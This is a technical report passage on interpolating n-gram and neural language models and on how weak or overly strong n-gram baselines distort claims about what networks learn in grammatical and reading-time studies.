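The LSTM's advantage on the Penn Treebank with only four preceding words suggests that similar words often have similar effects on what follows. What follows a word in a name or idiom is more arbitrary, but a count model can predict it well if it has seen the phrase before.

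## Mixing n-gram and neural models to test what each captures

An n-gram model may be better at predicting names and idioms, while a neural network may be better at generalizing from similar words. Comparing their average losses can't show these separate strengths, because a network with a lower average loss may still be worse on thousands of individual tokens. One way to test for them is to mix the models by averaging their probabilities for each token. If the mixture predicts new text much better than the network alone, the n-gram model probably contains information that the network's predictions lack.

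The mixture has the same form as the cache formula in an earlier section:

p_mix(w | context) = λ · p_ngram(w | context) + (1 − λ) · p_neural(w | context)

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and both models have to predict the same tokens.

Mixing two models helps when they give low probability to different tokens. Suppose a test text has only two tokens. One model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Each model has a perplexity of 1/√(0.9 · 0.1), or 3.3. An equal mixture gives both tokens a probability of 0.5, so its perplexity is 2, a gain of 0.74 bits per token. If both models had given 0.9 to the same token and 0.1 to the other, the mixture would have a perplexity of 3.3, the same as each model alone.

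### Tuning the weight

Researchers choose the mixing weight λ that gives the lowest perplexity on validation text. As when setting the weights in Jelinek-Mercer smoothing, they need to use text that was not used to count the n-grams.

A common way to find λ is expectation-maximization (EM), which starts with any weight between 0 and 1. For each validation token, the program calculates the n-gram model's share of the mixture's probability, λ · p_ngram / p_mix. It then sets λ to the average of these shares and repeats until λ stops changing. In the two-token example, the shares at λ = 0.5 are 0.9 and 0.1, which average to 0.5, so this weight is already the best one.

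A single λ treats the n-gram model as equally reliable in every context. In *Connecting and Comparing Language Model Interpolation Techniques*, Pusateri, Van Gysel and colleagues (2019) compare this with weights that depend on the probability each model assigns to the context. They mixed n-gram models trained on 32 subject areas and tested the mixtures on commands to smart speakers. Perplexity was 19.0 with equal weights, 10.7 with tuned fixed weights and 8.8 with context-dependent weights. The mixtures contained no neural models, but the results show how much of the benefit of mixing a poor choice of weights can hide.

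### Why some gain is almost guaranteed

Giving the n-gram model a weight of zero leaves the network unchanged, so the best mixture can't be worse than the network on the validation text. On a large test set from the same source, the mixture will rarely be noticeably worse.

A small positive weight λ on the n-gram model lowers the loss whenever the ratio p_ngram / p_neural, averaged over the actual tokens, is above 1. A few tokens can be enough to raise the average above 1. Suppose the n-gram model gives 99 out of 100 tokens half the network's probability and gives the remaining token 100 times the network's probability. The average ratio is about 1.5, so mixing helps, but the best λ is only 0.01 and the gain is 0.003 bits per token.

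If the network's probabilities were the true ones, the ratio would average at most 1 in the long run for any partner, and no mixture would help. A positive gain therefore shows only that the network's probabilities are imperfect, as they are in any real network. Even a uniform distribution can help an overconfident network by raising the probability of tokens to which the network assigned almost none.

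Only the size of the gain from mixing is informative. If a well-built n-gram model barely improves a network, the network's predictions already reflect most of what the n-gram model could add by mixing. A large gain is harder to interpret because it may come from training the two models on different text or from averaging two imperfect models.

### The One Billion Word combination

Chelba and colleagues mixed six models from the One Billion Word Benchmark and tuned the weights on held-out text.

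| Model | Perplexity alone | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, 1,024 units | 51.3 | 0.61 |
| Stupid Backoff 5-gram | 87.9 | 0.20 |
| Recurrent, 512 units | 54.5 | 0.13 |
| Kneser-Ney 5-gram | 67.6 | 0.06 |
| Recurrent, 256 units | 58.3 | 0.00 |
| Maximum entropy 4-gram | 101.3 | 0.00 |

The mixture had a perplexity of 43.8. This is 0.63 bits per word better than the Kneser-Ney model but only 0.23 bits better than the largest recurrent model, and the second recurrent model probably accounts for some of the 0.23-bit gain.

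Stupid Backoff received more than three times the weight of the Kneser-Ney model, although it performs much worse alone. Chelba and colleagues call this somewhat surprising. A possible explanation is that the networks already give sensible probabilities to unseen sequences, so Kneser-Ney's smoothing adds little. Stupid Backoff doesn't discount its counts, so it makes more confident predictions for sequences it has seen, which may make it more useful in the mixture.

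A model's weight depends on the other models in the mixture, so it doesn't measure how much that model has captured. The two 5-gram models use the same counts and can partly replace each other, so the Kneser-Ney model would probably get more weight without Stupid Backoff. The recurrent models also include 9-gram features, which leaves less for either count model to add. To find out what the Kneser-Ney model contributes, a researcher would have to remove it, retune the other weights and measure how much the loss rises. The benchmark paper doesn't report this experiment.

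### Separating better predictions from extra text

Neubig and Dyer (2016), in *Generalizing and Hybridizing Count-based and Neural Language Models*, mixed a Kneser-Ney 5-gram model with an LSTM. On the Penn Treebank, with both models trained on the same text, the 5-gram model had a perplexity of 140.8, the LSTM 105.9, and a fixed-weight mixture of the two 95.1. Mixing therefore lowered cross-entropy by 0.57 bits per word compared with the 5-gram model alone and by 0.16 bits compared with the LSTM alone.

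Better training could perhaps have given the LSTM a similar gain. In the previous section, the LSTM that treated each sentence separately reached a perplexity of 95 on this corpus without an n-gram model. A gain from mixing therefore applies to the particular network tested and isn't evidence of a limit of LSTMs in general.

Neubig and Dyer also built a hybrid in which a network sets new weights for every word. The network can put weight on the 5-gram model's whole distribution or directly on individual words. At first, because the 5-gram model predicted well from the start, the network learned to rely on it and reached a perplexity of 108.4, worse than the LSTM alone. Switching off the 5-gram model on a random half of the training examples forced the network to learn to predict words itself and lowered perplexity to 95.3.

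Neubig and Dyer also divided the training text into ten parts and took the counts for each part from the other nine, so that the counts excluded the text the hybrid was learning to predict. Otherwise, the network would have learned to give the 5-gram model far too much weight on new text.

They then added text to the counts while keeping the LSTM or the weight-setting network trained on the Penn Treebank.

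| Text used for the counts | Fixed weights | Weights set by a network |
|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 95.1 | 95.3 |
| Plus 39 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* | 70.5 | 68.3 |
| Plus 1.8 billion words of other news | 65.8 | 63.5 |

With fixed weights, the extra text improves the mixture by another 0.53 bits per word, so more than three quarters of the total gain over the LSTM comes from text that the LSTM never saw. Reporting only the fall from 105.9 to 65.8 would greatly exaggerate how much n-gram counts add to a network trained on the same text.

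With limited text, the evidence for adding n-gram models is less favourable for transformers. Liu and colleagues report that Khandelwal et al. (2020) found no substantial improvement from adding n-gram models to a transformer, whereas Mikolov and Zweig (2012) had found that a Kneser-Ney 5-gram model improved recurrent networks. Transformers may learn more of what an n-gram model captures than recurrent networks do, but the studies differ in more than network design.

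### Infini-gram's mixtures

Liu and colleagues mixed neural models with their ∞-gram model, which draws on far more text. They tuned two mixing weights on the Pile's validation set, one for contexts with only one known next token and one for all other contexts.

The table shows results on the Pile's test set, with the counts taken from the Pile's training set after decontamination.

| Network | Trained on the Pile | Perplexity alone | Perplexity mixed | Reduction in loss |
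|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1.6 billion parameters | No | 14.61 | 9.93 | 0.56 bits |
| GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion | Yes | 8.61 | 7.36 | 0.23 bits |
| Llama-2, 70 billion | Not public | 4.65 | 4.20 | 0.15 bits |

Liu and colleagues describe these gains as improvements of 34%, 16% and 12%. The plain reductions in perplexity are 32%, 15% and 10%. Their measure is larger because it counts from 1, the lowest possible perplexity:

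improvement = 1 − (PPL_mixed − 1) / (PPL_alone − 1)

Llama-2's perplexity falls by 0.45 from 4.65. This is a 10% reduction in perplexity, but a 12% reduction in its distance from 1, which starts at 3.65. The two percentages are nearly equal at high perplexities and differ more as perplexity approaches 1. Reporting the reduction in bits avoids choosing between them and allows comparison with the gaps in the rest of this report.

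#### How much of the gain comes from new data

The smallest GPT-2 gains 0.75 bits, compared with 0.38 for the smallest GPT-Neo, although both have about 120 million parameters. As before, the likely reason is that only GPT-Neo had trained on the Pile. Other differences between the networks could contribute, but the Pile being new to GPT-2 may well explain about half of its gain.

The experiments with SILO, a family of networks trained on text with few copyright restrictions, show the effect of training data more clearly. All three versions have 1.3 billion parameters and were each mixed with counts from the whole Pile. The table gives their perplexity on Wikipedia.

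| SILO's training text | Alone | Mixed | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public domain | 28.42 | 14.44 | 0.98 bits |
| Plus permissively licensed software | 20.02 | 11.84 | 0.76 bits |
| Plus text that requires attribution | 10.76 | 8.41 | 0.36 bits |

As the network's own training text becomes broader, the counts add less. The paper's largest reported improvement, 73%, comes from the public-domain version tested on company emails, where perplexity fell from 15.71 to 4.85. The result is striking for someone who wants to add new text to a network with little compute, but it is weak evidence that networks fail to learn what counts can capture.

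GPT-Neo's gain is stronger evidence, because the n-gram counts come from the corpus it was trained on. The gain shrinks as the networks get larger, from 0.38 bits at 125 million parameters to 0.20 at 2.7 billion. GPT-J, a larger network also trained on the Pile, gains 0.15 bits. Larger networks apparently learn more of what the counts contain. The remaining gain suggests that even GPT-J doesn't use some exact sequences from its training text as effectively as a lookup does, though averaging with any other good model might also have helped a little.

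N-gram counts from more text can partly make up for a smaller network. When Liu and colleagues added RedPajama to the Pile counts, the mixture with the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 had a perplexity of 4.42, lower than the 4.65 of the 70-billion-parameter version alone. Since Llama-2's training corpus isn't public, it is unclear how much of this gain comes from counting and how much from the extra text.

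#### Better weights and worse text

Fixed weights can understate the value of an ∞-gram model, whose predictions vary widely in reliability. On the new Wikipedia articles described in the section on leakage, the usual weights lowered Llama-2's loss by at most 0.08 bits per token. The loss fell by 0.04 to 0.26 bits per token when a classifier set the weight for each token, based on which suffixes of the context occurred in the corpus and how often. Llama-2's own perplexity differs slightly between the two experiments, so the comparison is approximate.

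Lower perplexity doesn't mean the mixture generates better text. Liu and colleagues warn that mixing might not help with open-ended generation and might harm it. In preliminary experiments, the ∞-gram model sometimes predicted completely irrelevant tokens, which made the text digress.

A perplexity test hides this problem because it always supplies the real preceding text, even after a bad prediction. Suppose the ∞-gram model has a weight of 0.1 and gives a probability of 1 to an irrelevant token that the network gives almost none. If the real text continues differently, the mixture's loss on the next token is only 0.15 bits higher than the network's. But when the mixture generates text, it will sample the irrelevant token about 10% of the time, and all later tokens will be conditioned on it.

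### Controls for a mixing test

Taking the n-gram counts only from the network's training text rules out extra data, the most obvious alternative explanation for a gain from mixing. Neubig and Dyer's Penn Treebank result meets this condition, but their results with extra news text do not.

Mixing the neural model with a second network instead of the n-gram model controls for the benefit of averaging. Researchers often average networks that differ only in their random starting values, because these networks make somewhat different errors. The second network should train on the same text as the n-gram model and have about the same loss, since a stronger partner would probably help more. The table gives a hypothetical result.

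| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Main network | 4.00 bits |
| n-gram model or small network, alone | 5.00 bits |
| Main network with small network | 3.95 bits |
| Main network with n-gram model | 3.85 bits |

Mixing in the n-gram model improves the main network by 0.15 bits, but mixing in the small network, which doesn't use counts, improves it by 0.05 bits. The 0.10-bit difference is better evidence than the full 0.15 bits that counting captures something the networks miss.

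The One Billion Word mixture comes closest to this control, because it includes several recurrent networks, and the second got twice the weight of the Kneser-Ney model. Liu and colleagues compare mixing in the ∞-gram model with mixing in a retrieval model, which finds training contexts that produce similar internal states in the network and uses the words that followed them. On Wikipedia, the retrieval model lowered the perplexity of the middle version of SILO from about 20 to 14.5, while the ∞-gram model lowered it to 11.8. But the retrieval model could search at most 1.2 billion tokens, and the ∞-gram model used 360 billion, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better with the same text.

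#### Finding the tokens that improve

To see where the n-gram model helps, a researcher can calculate the gain for each token as log₂(p_mix / p_neural) and average it separately for groups such as names, numbers, rare words and the later pieces of words that the tokenizer has split.

As with a cache, a large gain on one token can offset small losses on many others, so a small average gain can come almost entirely from a few names or stock phrases.

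When Neubig and Dyer compared their models separately, the LSTM was better overall, but n-gram models tended to do better on words that were rare in the training text. This fits the idea that an n-gram table can store a rare phrase after one occurrence, while a network may need more examples to learn it.

The choice of groups can bias the result. *N-gram Is Back* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2022) sorted validation sentences into five equal groups by their perplexity under a 5-gram model. In the easiest group, the 5-gram model was slightly better than a transformer with the GPT-2 design. But a sentence on which the 5-gram model happens to do well is more likely to end up in that group, so the sorting favours that model there.

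Grouping tokens by effective n, as in the section on leakage, avoids this problem. If the gain is mostly at high effective n, the n-gram model mainly helps with long passages that occur in the corpus. A large gain at low effective n would be more surprising, because it would suggest the network has learned some short, common sequences poorly. The researcher should tune the weight separately for each group on validation text, since a single weight may be too high where matches are short and too low where they are long.

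### Training a network around an n-gram model

Li and colleagues trained a network to learn what a 5-gram model leaves unexplained. Instead of averaging probabilities, their method multiplies the network's output by a power of the 5-gram probability:

p(w | context) ∝ p_ngram(w | context)^α · exp(z_w)

Here z_w is the network's score for the word w, and α controls the influence of the 5-gram model. If the 5-gram model already predicts a word well, the loss on that word is small and training changes the network little, so more of the training signal comes from words that the 5-gram model predicts badly.

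On WikiText-103, the 5-gram model alone had a perplexity of 116.4. The combined method lowered perplexity from 22.2 to 21.3 for a model with the GPT-2 design and from 18.9 to 18.2 for another transformer, gains of 0.06 and 0.05 bits per word. Both models were trained on the same corpus.

Plain averaging of probabilities did much worse, with a perplexity of 60.2. Li and colleagues explain that the average is likely to be worse than the network alone because the n-gram model is weaker. But a mixture with a well-tuned weight can't be worse than the network alone, since tuning could give the n-gram model zero weight. The loss of a mixture is never higher than the weighted average of the two models' losses, so if the 5-gram model in this mixture had the reported perplexity of 116.4, its weight must have been at least 0.6 to produce a perplexity of 60.2. The paper doesn't state the weight, and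 the result is not evidence that averaging fails.

The small gains from the combined method may not show what an ordinary network is missing. In translation experiments, Li and colleagues reduced α to zero over the first 10,000 training steps, so the finished system no longer used the 5-gram model. It still averaged 33.97 BLEU, compared with 33.79 for a system that kept the 5-gram model and 33.32 for one trained without it. At least in translation, the n-gram model can help by guiding early training, even if the finished network doesn't need its predictions.

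#### Feeding predictions into the network

COUNT, a method that Magnusson and colleagues published in October 2026, adds n-gram predictions to a transformer's input. If the text ends with "New York", the n-gram table's most likely next tokens might be "City", with a score of 0.3, and "Times", with 0.2. The transformer has an output vector for each token, which it uses to score that token as a prediction. COUNT multiplies the vector for "City" by 0.3 and the vector for "Times" by 0.2, then adds the results. The full method does this for eight candidates at each of six context lengths, averages the six sums and adds the average to the current token's input vector.

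The later layers can then combine the n-gram predictions with the rest of the context. If the text is about newspapers, for example, the network can learn to favour "Times" even though "City" has the higher count. A fixed mixing weight would add the same amount to "City" regardless of the topic.

COUNT improved general performance more than mixing the same tables into the output of a standard transformer. But Magnusson and colleagues fixed the mixing weight at 0.1 in the main comparison, so a tuned weight might have narrowed the difference. They also trained a 190-million-parameter network with output mixing throughout, which worked no better than adding the mixture after training. Li and colleagues did not test adding the 5-gram model to a finished language model without further training, so their gains in language modelling may not have required joint training either.

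As the section on parameter counts explained, a standard transformer can match COUNT's loss with 46–89% more computation, so COUNT's advantage doesn't show that transformers can't learn some kind of n-gram statistic. Equal loss also doesn't mean that the larger transformer has learned the same sequences that COUNT looks up. COUNT has the same data problem as the mixture with GPT-2, because the tables cover far more text than the networks were trained on.

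## How the choice of baseline changes claims about what a network has learned

Readers usually can't repeat a published comparison with a fixed-window network or a mixture, but they can check the baseline's order, smoothing, training text and units, and work out what a stronger baseline would have changed. In some well-known studies, a stronger baseline would probably have removed much of the gap between the network and the baseline, though in others no n-gram model of the same order could have done better.

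### A network that copies and models that invent

A grammatical rule is productive if speakers can apply it to new words. Someone who has only heard "a gavagai" can also say "the gavagai". Phillips and Hodas (2017), in *Assessing the Linguistic Productivity of Unsupervised Deep Neural Networks*, asked whether a neural network can do this. They used an autoencoder, which learns to compress a sentence into a short list of numbers and rebuild the sentence from them. They trained it on about 930,000 utterances from adults to young children, with a vocabulary of 3,000 words.

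The measure of productivity was overlap, the share of nouns in a text that occur directly after "a" in some places and directly after "the" in others. The baselines were bigram and trigram models with modified Kneser-Ney smoothing, built from the same utterances.

| Source of the text | Different nouns | Determiner-noun pairs | Pairs per noun | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 1,390 | 34,138 | 24.6 | 59.3% |
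| Best autoencoder | 816 | 31,181 | 38.2 | 59.4% |
| Bigram model | 1,780 | 5,177 | 2.9 | 28.6% |
| Trigram model | 2,506 | 4,595 | 1.8 | 22.1% |

The autoencoder matches the adults, and the n-gram models match them much less closely. The smoothing and training text of the baselines are reasonable, but the models had different tasks. The autoencoder received a whole adult sentence and had to reproduce it, while the n-gram models received only the first word and had to generate the rest. A program that copied every sentence unchanged would match the adults exactly without learning any rule.

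Overlap also depends on how often each noun occurs. In the training text, "a" accounts for 39.3% of these determiners and "the" for 60.7%. If a noun takes them at these rates, the probability that it has occurred with both after s occurrences is

1 − 0.393^s − 0.607^s

The expected overlap is zero for a noun that occurs once, 48% for one that occurs twice and 99% for one that occurs ten times. The n-gram models produced only two or three pairs per noun, so their overlap would have been low even if they had applied the rule perfectly.

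Phillips and Hodas calculated an expected overlap for each text that takes this into account. The bigram and trigram models exceeded their expected values of 17.6% and 11.2%, while the best autoencoder fell 31 points short of its expected 90.8%. The adults also fell short, by 18 points, so the formula does not reliably rank the models. But it does show that we can't conclude from the raw scores that the network is more productive.

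These models produced about a seventh as many determiner-noun pairs as adult speech contains, which suggests a problem with the sampling. A Kneser-Ney model predicts each word about as often as it occurs in training, so text sampled from its probabilities should contain roughly as many pairs as adult speech. The paper describes drawing each word "from the set of possible n-grams", which may mean that rare sequences came up too often.

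A fairer comparison would sample from the n-gram models until they had produced as many pairs as the autoencoder. Their overlap would then rise, and in a long enough sample would approach 100%, because a smoothed model gives every noun some probability after both determiners. A high overlap is therefore weak evidence of a grammatical rule in either kind of model. Phillips and Hodas call their work preliminary and don't claim to have proved productivity.

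### When the deciding word is outside the window

Tests of grammar avoid this mismatch by giving every model the same sentences. A model is correct if it gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, generated about 350,000 such pairs from templates. One pair is "The farmer that the parents love swims" and the ungrammatical "The farmer that the parents love swim".

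In "The farmer that the parents love swims", the verb has to be singular because its subject is "farmer". A 5-gram model predicts the verb from "that the parents love", and "farmer" is one word too far back. The model can still get this sentence right by luck, for example because "swims" is more common than "swim" in its corpus. It can also score well on a test by making the verb agree with the nearest noun, if that noun usually has the same number as the subject.

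Marvin and Linzen removed these cues by including every combination of singular and plural nouns.

| Beginning of the sentence | Context of a 5-gram model | Correct verb |
|---|---|---|
| The farmer that the parent loves | that the parent loves | swims |
| The farmers that the parent loves | that the parent loves | swim |
| The farmer that the parents love | that the parents love | swims |
| The farmers that the parents love | that the parents love | swim |

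Each four-word context occurs twice, with opposite answers. A 5-gram model is therefore right once and wrong once whichever verb it ranks higher, so its accuracy must be 50%, which is what the 5-gram model in the study scored. Better smoothing, a larger corpus, or a neural network that uses the same four words would not change this. An n-gram model needs order 6 or higher to include "farmer" in its context.

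The study's LSTM also scored 50%, although its loss on Wikipedia text was one bit per word lower than the 5-gram model's. A large gap in average loss therefore does not guarantee that a network can handle a particular grammatical construction.

The breakdown by noun number shows how little the LSTM used the subject. If a model ignores the subject, its accuracies on two sentence types with the same context must add up to 100%.

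| Model | Sum for singular "parent" | Sum for plural "parents" |
|---|---|---|
| Any 5-gram model | 100% | 100% |
| LSTM | 83% + 18% = 101% | 51% + 50% = 101% |
| LSTM also trained on grammatical labels | 77% + 53% = 130% | 30% + 73% = 103% |
| People | 96% + 77% = 173% | 90% + 80% = 170% |

The ordinary LSTM's scores are almost exactly what a model with no access to the subject would produce. But Marvin and Linzen report that the LSTM typically gave the grammatical verb a higher probability at the verb itself, so scoring whole sentences may hide some learning.

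Balancing the nouns doesn't remove every cue. In "The officers that love the skater smile", the subject "officers" is outside a 5-gram model's context, but "love" is inside it. "Love" is plural because its subject is also "officers", so a good enough 5-gram model could use it to predict "smile" rather than "smiles". Researchers should check whether any word inside the window predicts the right answer before treating success on a test as evidence of long-range structure.

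### The baselines in three grammatical tests

*Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2018) tested agreement between distant words in Italian, English, Hebrew and Russian. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) is a broader English benchmark, with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs covering 12 grammatical categories. All three studies used 5-gram models but trained them on very different amounts of text.

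| Test | Text for the 5-gram model | Text for the network | 5-gram accuracy | Network accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulordava and colleagues, English nonsense sentences | 90 million words of Wikipedia | Same | 43.4% | 74.1% (LSTM) |
| Marvin and Linzen, simple agreement | 90 million words of Wikipedia | Same | 79% | 94% (LSTM) |
| Warstadt and colleagues, all categories | 3.1 billion tokens of news | 83 million tokens of Wikipedia | 61.2% | 69.8% (LSTM) |
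| Warstadt and colleagues, all categories | 3.1 billion tokens of news | About 8 billion tokens of web text | 61.2% | 81.5% (GPT-2) |

The first two studies used Kneser-Ney smoothing. Their scores come from comparing the probabilities of two sentences under the same model, so they don't need conversion to bits per byte. The choice of units can still affect the scores. The LSTM in the BLiMP study used whole words and did 5.2 points worse on nouns with irregular plurals. Warstadt and colleagues attribute this to the larger share of those nouns missing from its vocabulary.

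#### Failures inside the window

Simple agreement, as in "The author laughs", needs only a bigram. The 5-gram model still failed on a fifth of these pairs because some combinations of subject and verb never occurred in its 90 million words of training text. In those cases it defaulted to the verb form that was more frequent overall.

The n-gram baseline also scored only 50% on verbs inside a relative clause, as in "the parents love" versus "the parents loves", where the subject is again right next to the verb. The LSTM scored 84%. This lead can't be evidence that the LSTM learned long-range structure, and a stronger baseline could probably remove much of it. A larger corpus would contain more of the word pairs, and a count model that groups words into classes could learn that plural nouns usually precede plural verbs.

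Results from BLiMP support this. In four of its six subject-verb agreement sets, the subject is next to the verb. According to *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, BLiMP's 5-gram model, which had far more training text, came only slightly behind the neural models on each of these four sets.

Another BLiMP result shows that sparse counts can look like a failure to learn grammar. When choosing between "man" and "men", the 5-gram model scored about 35 points lower in sentences like "Ron saw that nice man" than in sentences like "Ron saw that man". The neural models' scores dropped by only 3 to 5 points. The deciding word "that" is within the 5-gram model's context in both cases, but "that nice man" is much rarer than "that man". One of Goodman's skipping models could ignore "nice" and use "that", so it would probably recover part of the difference.

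#### Nonsense sentences and a fixed-window control

Even when the word that determines the answer is far away, a network may get the answer right without using grammar. *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* (2018) gives the example "The dogs playing in the neighborhood park bark". Parks don't bark, so a model can identify the subject from meaning alone.

Gulordava and colleagues therefore replaced the content words in real sentences with random words of the same grammatical form. They also tested an LSTM restricted to the same window as the 5-gram model. The table shows accuracy on the nonsense sentences.

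| Model | Italian | English | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More frequent form | 54.1% | 42.5% | 63.1% | 54.0% |
| Kneser-Ney 5-gram | 52.8% | 43.4% | 61.7% | 56.8% |
| 5-gram LSTM | 78.0% | 58.2% | 77.5% | 85.7% |
| Full LSTM | 85.5% | 74.1% | 80.8% | 88.8% |

The Kneser-Ney model does about as well as always choosing the more frequent form. Raising its order would help little, because random combinations of words are unlikely to occur in any corpus. The full LSTM leads it by 19 to 33 points, but the 5-gram LSTM already accounts for 48% of that lead in English and 90% in Russian. That leaves 3 to 16 points for words outside the 5-gram window. Without the 5-gram LSTM as a control, a reader might credit the whole lead to the full LSTM's longer context.

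The 5-gram LSTM can do this well partly because the word that determines the agreement is sometimes inside its window. The test requires at least three words between the two that agree, and when there are exactly three, the first of the two fits in a 5-gram window. The Hebrew sentences average 3.6 words in between, so at least a third of them must have exactly three. Other nearby words can also indicate the correct form. In one Italian example, the adjective "festivo" (festive) is singular and stands close to "giovanile" (youthful), whose number the model has to predict.

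The full LSTM's remaining lead is better evidence that it tracks agreement over longer distances. But the English evidence is limited, because the nonsense sentences come from only 41 originals. On those originals, the full LSTM's lead of 10.8 points over the 5-gram LSTM amounts to four or five sentences.

The loss figures give a separate reason to doubt the Kneser-Ney baseline. Its perplexity on English validation text was 168.9, compared with 71.6 for the 5-gram LSTM, a gap of 1.24 bits per word. Chelba and colleagues found a gap of 0.43 bits on the much smaller Penn Treebank and almost none on a much larger corpus. The Kneser-Ney model may have been poorly tuned, or the two perplexities may have been calculated with different treatments of unknown words. Better smoothing could narrow the gap in loss but would hardly affect the nonsense sentences.

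#### Reading the BLiMP baseline by category

Warstadt and colleagues describe the 5-gram model as performing poorly in every category and conclude that local word statistics alone probably can't solve BLiMP. Yet the 5-gram model beat the LSTM, Transformer-XL, or both in four of the 12 categories.

| Category | 5-gram | LSTM | Transformer-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument structure | 71.9% | 73.2% | 69.5% |
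| Control and raising | 68.5% | 67.0% | 71.5% |
| Irregular forms | 79.5% | 89.1% | 78.2% |
| Island effects | 57.2% | 46.6% | 48.4% |

The 5-gram baseline was trained on 37 times as much text as the LSTM. A 5-gram model trained on the LSTM's corpus would probably have scored lower, so the LSTM's overall lead of 8.6 points may understate its advantage over an n-gram model trained on the same text. GPT-2 was trained on more than twice as much text as the baseline, so its lead of 20.3 points may slightly overstate its advantage.

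The 5-gram model scores far below chance when a noun of the opposite number comes between subject and verb, as in "The sisters who met Cheryl bake", because it tends to match the verb to the nearby noun. A model without access to the subject would score 50% in a balanced test. Part of the networks' lead on these sentences therefore comes from the baseline following a cue that is always wrong.

Scores far from 50% can also expose faults in a test. Marvin and Linzen compared "No students have ever lived here" with the ungrammatical "Most students have ever lived here". Their 5-gram model chose correctly only 6% of the time, apparently because "most students" is more common than "no students". The LSTM scored 40%. As they acknowledge, the two sentences differ in word frequency as well as grammar, so the networks' scores are hard to interpret.

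### N-gram models and human reading times

People read predictable words faster. But as networks get better at predicting text, their predictions can become a worse guide to reading times. In *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, Michaelov and Levy (2026) propose that reading times follow simple n-gram statistics and that large networks move away from these statistics as they train.

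One study counted word sequences one to five words long in six corpora, ranging from tens of billions to trillions of tokens, and used Stupid Backoff to turn the counts into scores. It then compared the scores with eye-tracking data for 2,449 words from 55 passages. Single-word frequencies and bigrams correlated best with reading times, and each higher order correlated less well.

A better-smoothed 5-gram model would probably not overturn the finding that low orders fit reading times best. Stupid Backoff gives erratic scores for rare contexts, which could in principle explain the finding. But if poor estimates were the main problem, larger corpora should have helped, because their counts are more reliable. For orders of 3 and above, the correlation with reading times was generally lower in larger corpora.

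A better baseline could also change the finding that the neural networks, at their best, fit reading times slightly better than the n-gram scores did. Michaelov and Levy suggest that the networks may just have learned better smoothing, or that readers may also respond to something like similarity of meaning between words. A Kneser-Ney trigram model built from the network's own corpus would help separate these explanations. Without one, the networks' small advantage is weak evidence that readers use more than n-gram statistics.

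Michaelov and Levy also followed networks through training and found that the networks fitted reading times best at about the stage when their predictions were most like those of bigram or trigram models. In the Pythia networks, similarity to bigram predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with fit to the time readers first spent on a word. Both measures rise and then fall during training, so anything else that peaks at the same stage would also correlate strongly with the fit to reading times. The pattern recurred in two other families of networks and in data from people reading a novel, which makes coincidence less likely.

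### Baselines with too many advantages

A baseline can also hide what a network has learned. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* compares BabyBERTa, a small transformer trained on speech to children, with two 5-gram models trained on the same speech, one predicting words and the other parts of speech. On 11 of the 23 sets in Zorro, a simpler benchmark than BLiMP, at least one of the 5-gram models beat BabyBERTa. On BLiMP, the count is 21 of 67 sets in the paper's text but 23 in its table.

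These results are a good reason to doubt that the benchmarks require much grammar. But picking the better of two baselines after seeing their scores favours the baseline. The part-of-speech model also benefited from an outside tagger, which labelled words with categories that BabyBERTa had to learn without one.

The paper also reports an "oracle", which counts a sentence pair as correct if either 5-gram model gets it right. The oracle scores 83.4% on Zorro, compared with 78.9% for BabyBERTa. However, two models that guess at random would score 75% under this rule, since both are wrong only a quarter of the time. The two 5-gram models score 63.4% and 57.6% separately. If their errors were independent, the oracle would score

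1 − (1 − 0.634) · (1 − 0.576) = 84.5%

The oracle's actual score is therefore close to what the rule would produce from two weak models. A real baseline would have to choose between the two without access to the correct answer. Anyone who treated the oracle as an ordinary baseline could wrongly conclude that BabyBERTa had learned nothing useful beyond 5-gram statistics.

Leaked test text can have the same effect, as can a cache that learns from the test document when the network can't.

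### What a gap supports

A stronger baseline could weaken any claim that depends on how well a particular n-gram model performed. Examples are claims that a network has a lower average loss, better agreement between neighbouring words or a higher overlap score than the n-gram model. More training text, better smoothing or word classes could narrow each of these gaps.

Success on a balanced test is much safer evidence that a network uses earlier words when the deciding word is outside the n-gram's window. If no word inside the window indicates the answer, accuracy reliably above 50% must come from earlier words. This doesn't prove that the network represents sentence structure. In both BLiMP sets with distracting nouns, the subject is always the first noun in the sentence, so the network could succeed with the rule that the verb agrees with the first noun. Marvin and Linzen also used sentences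 such as "The bankers knew the officer smiles", where that rule fails.

#### Unlimited order

Some would object that nothing a language model does can be "beyond n-grams". The probability of a text is the product of each token's probability given all the tokens before it, and a table with a large enough n could store all of these probabilities. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) similarly notes that an n-gram model with a very large n should work perfectly if every reasonable sentence appeared several times in the corpus, but that no corpus is large enough.

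The objection is right that an n-gram table of order 1,001 could store the distribution computed by a network that reads at most 1,000 tokens. Claims that a network goes beyond n-grams therefore need a stated order, estimator and training corpus. For example, other researchers can test the claim that a network has a lower loss than interpolated Kneser-Ney models up to order 10 built from the same text. This claim concerns what each method can learn from a limited corpus, which is usually what people want to know.

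#### Generalizing across similar words

Another objection is that a network can learn more than token statistics even with the same window as the n-gram model. If it learns that "farmer" and "pilot" are used in similar ways, it has learned a category that a table of word counts does not contain.

Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, trained transformers on an artificial language with four main word categories that appeared in a fixed order. Three of the categories had subcategories that determined which words could follow which. The vectors of one network separated two main categories by step 24,000, larger subcategories by step 69,000 and the smallest ones by step 134,000, so the network learned broad categories before it learned the restrictions on particular groups of words.

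Good predictions on new sentences in this language would not distinguish the network from a bigram model. The training set contained 95% of all permitted sentences, so it almost certainly included every permitted pair of neighbouring words, and a bigram table could handle a new sentence by looking up its pairs. The evidence that the network learned categories comes from the vectors and the order in which they separated. A stricter test would remove some word pairs from training and compare the network with a count model that uses word classes.

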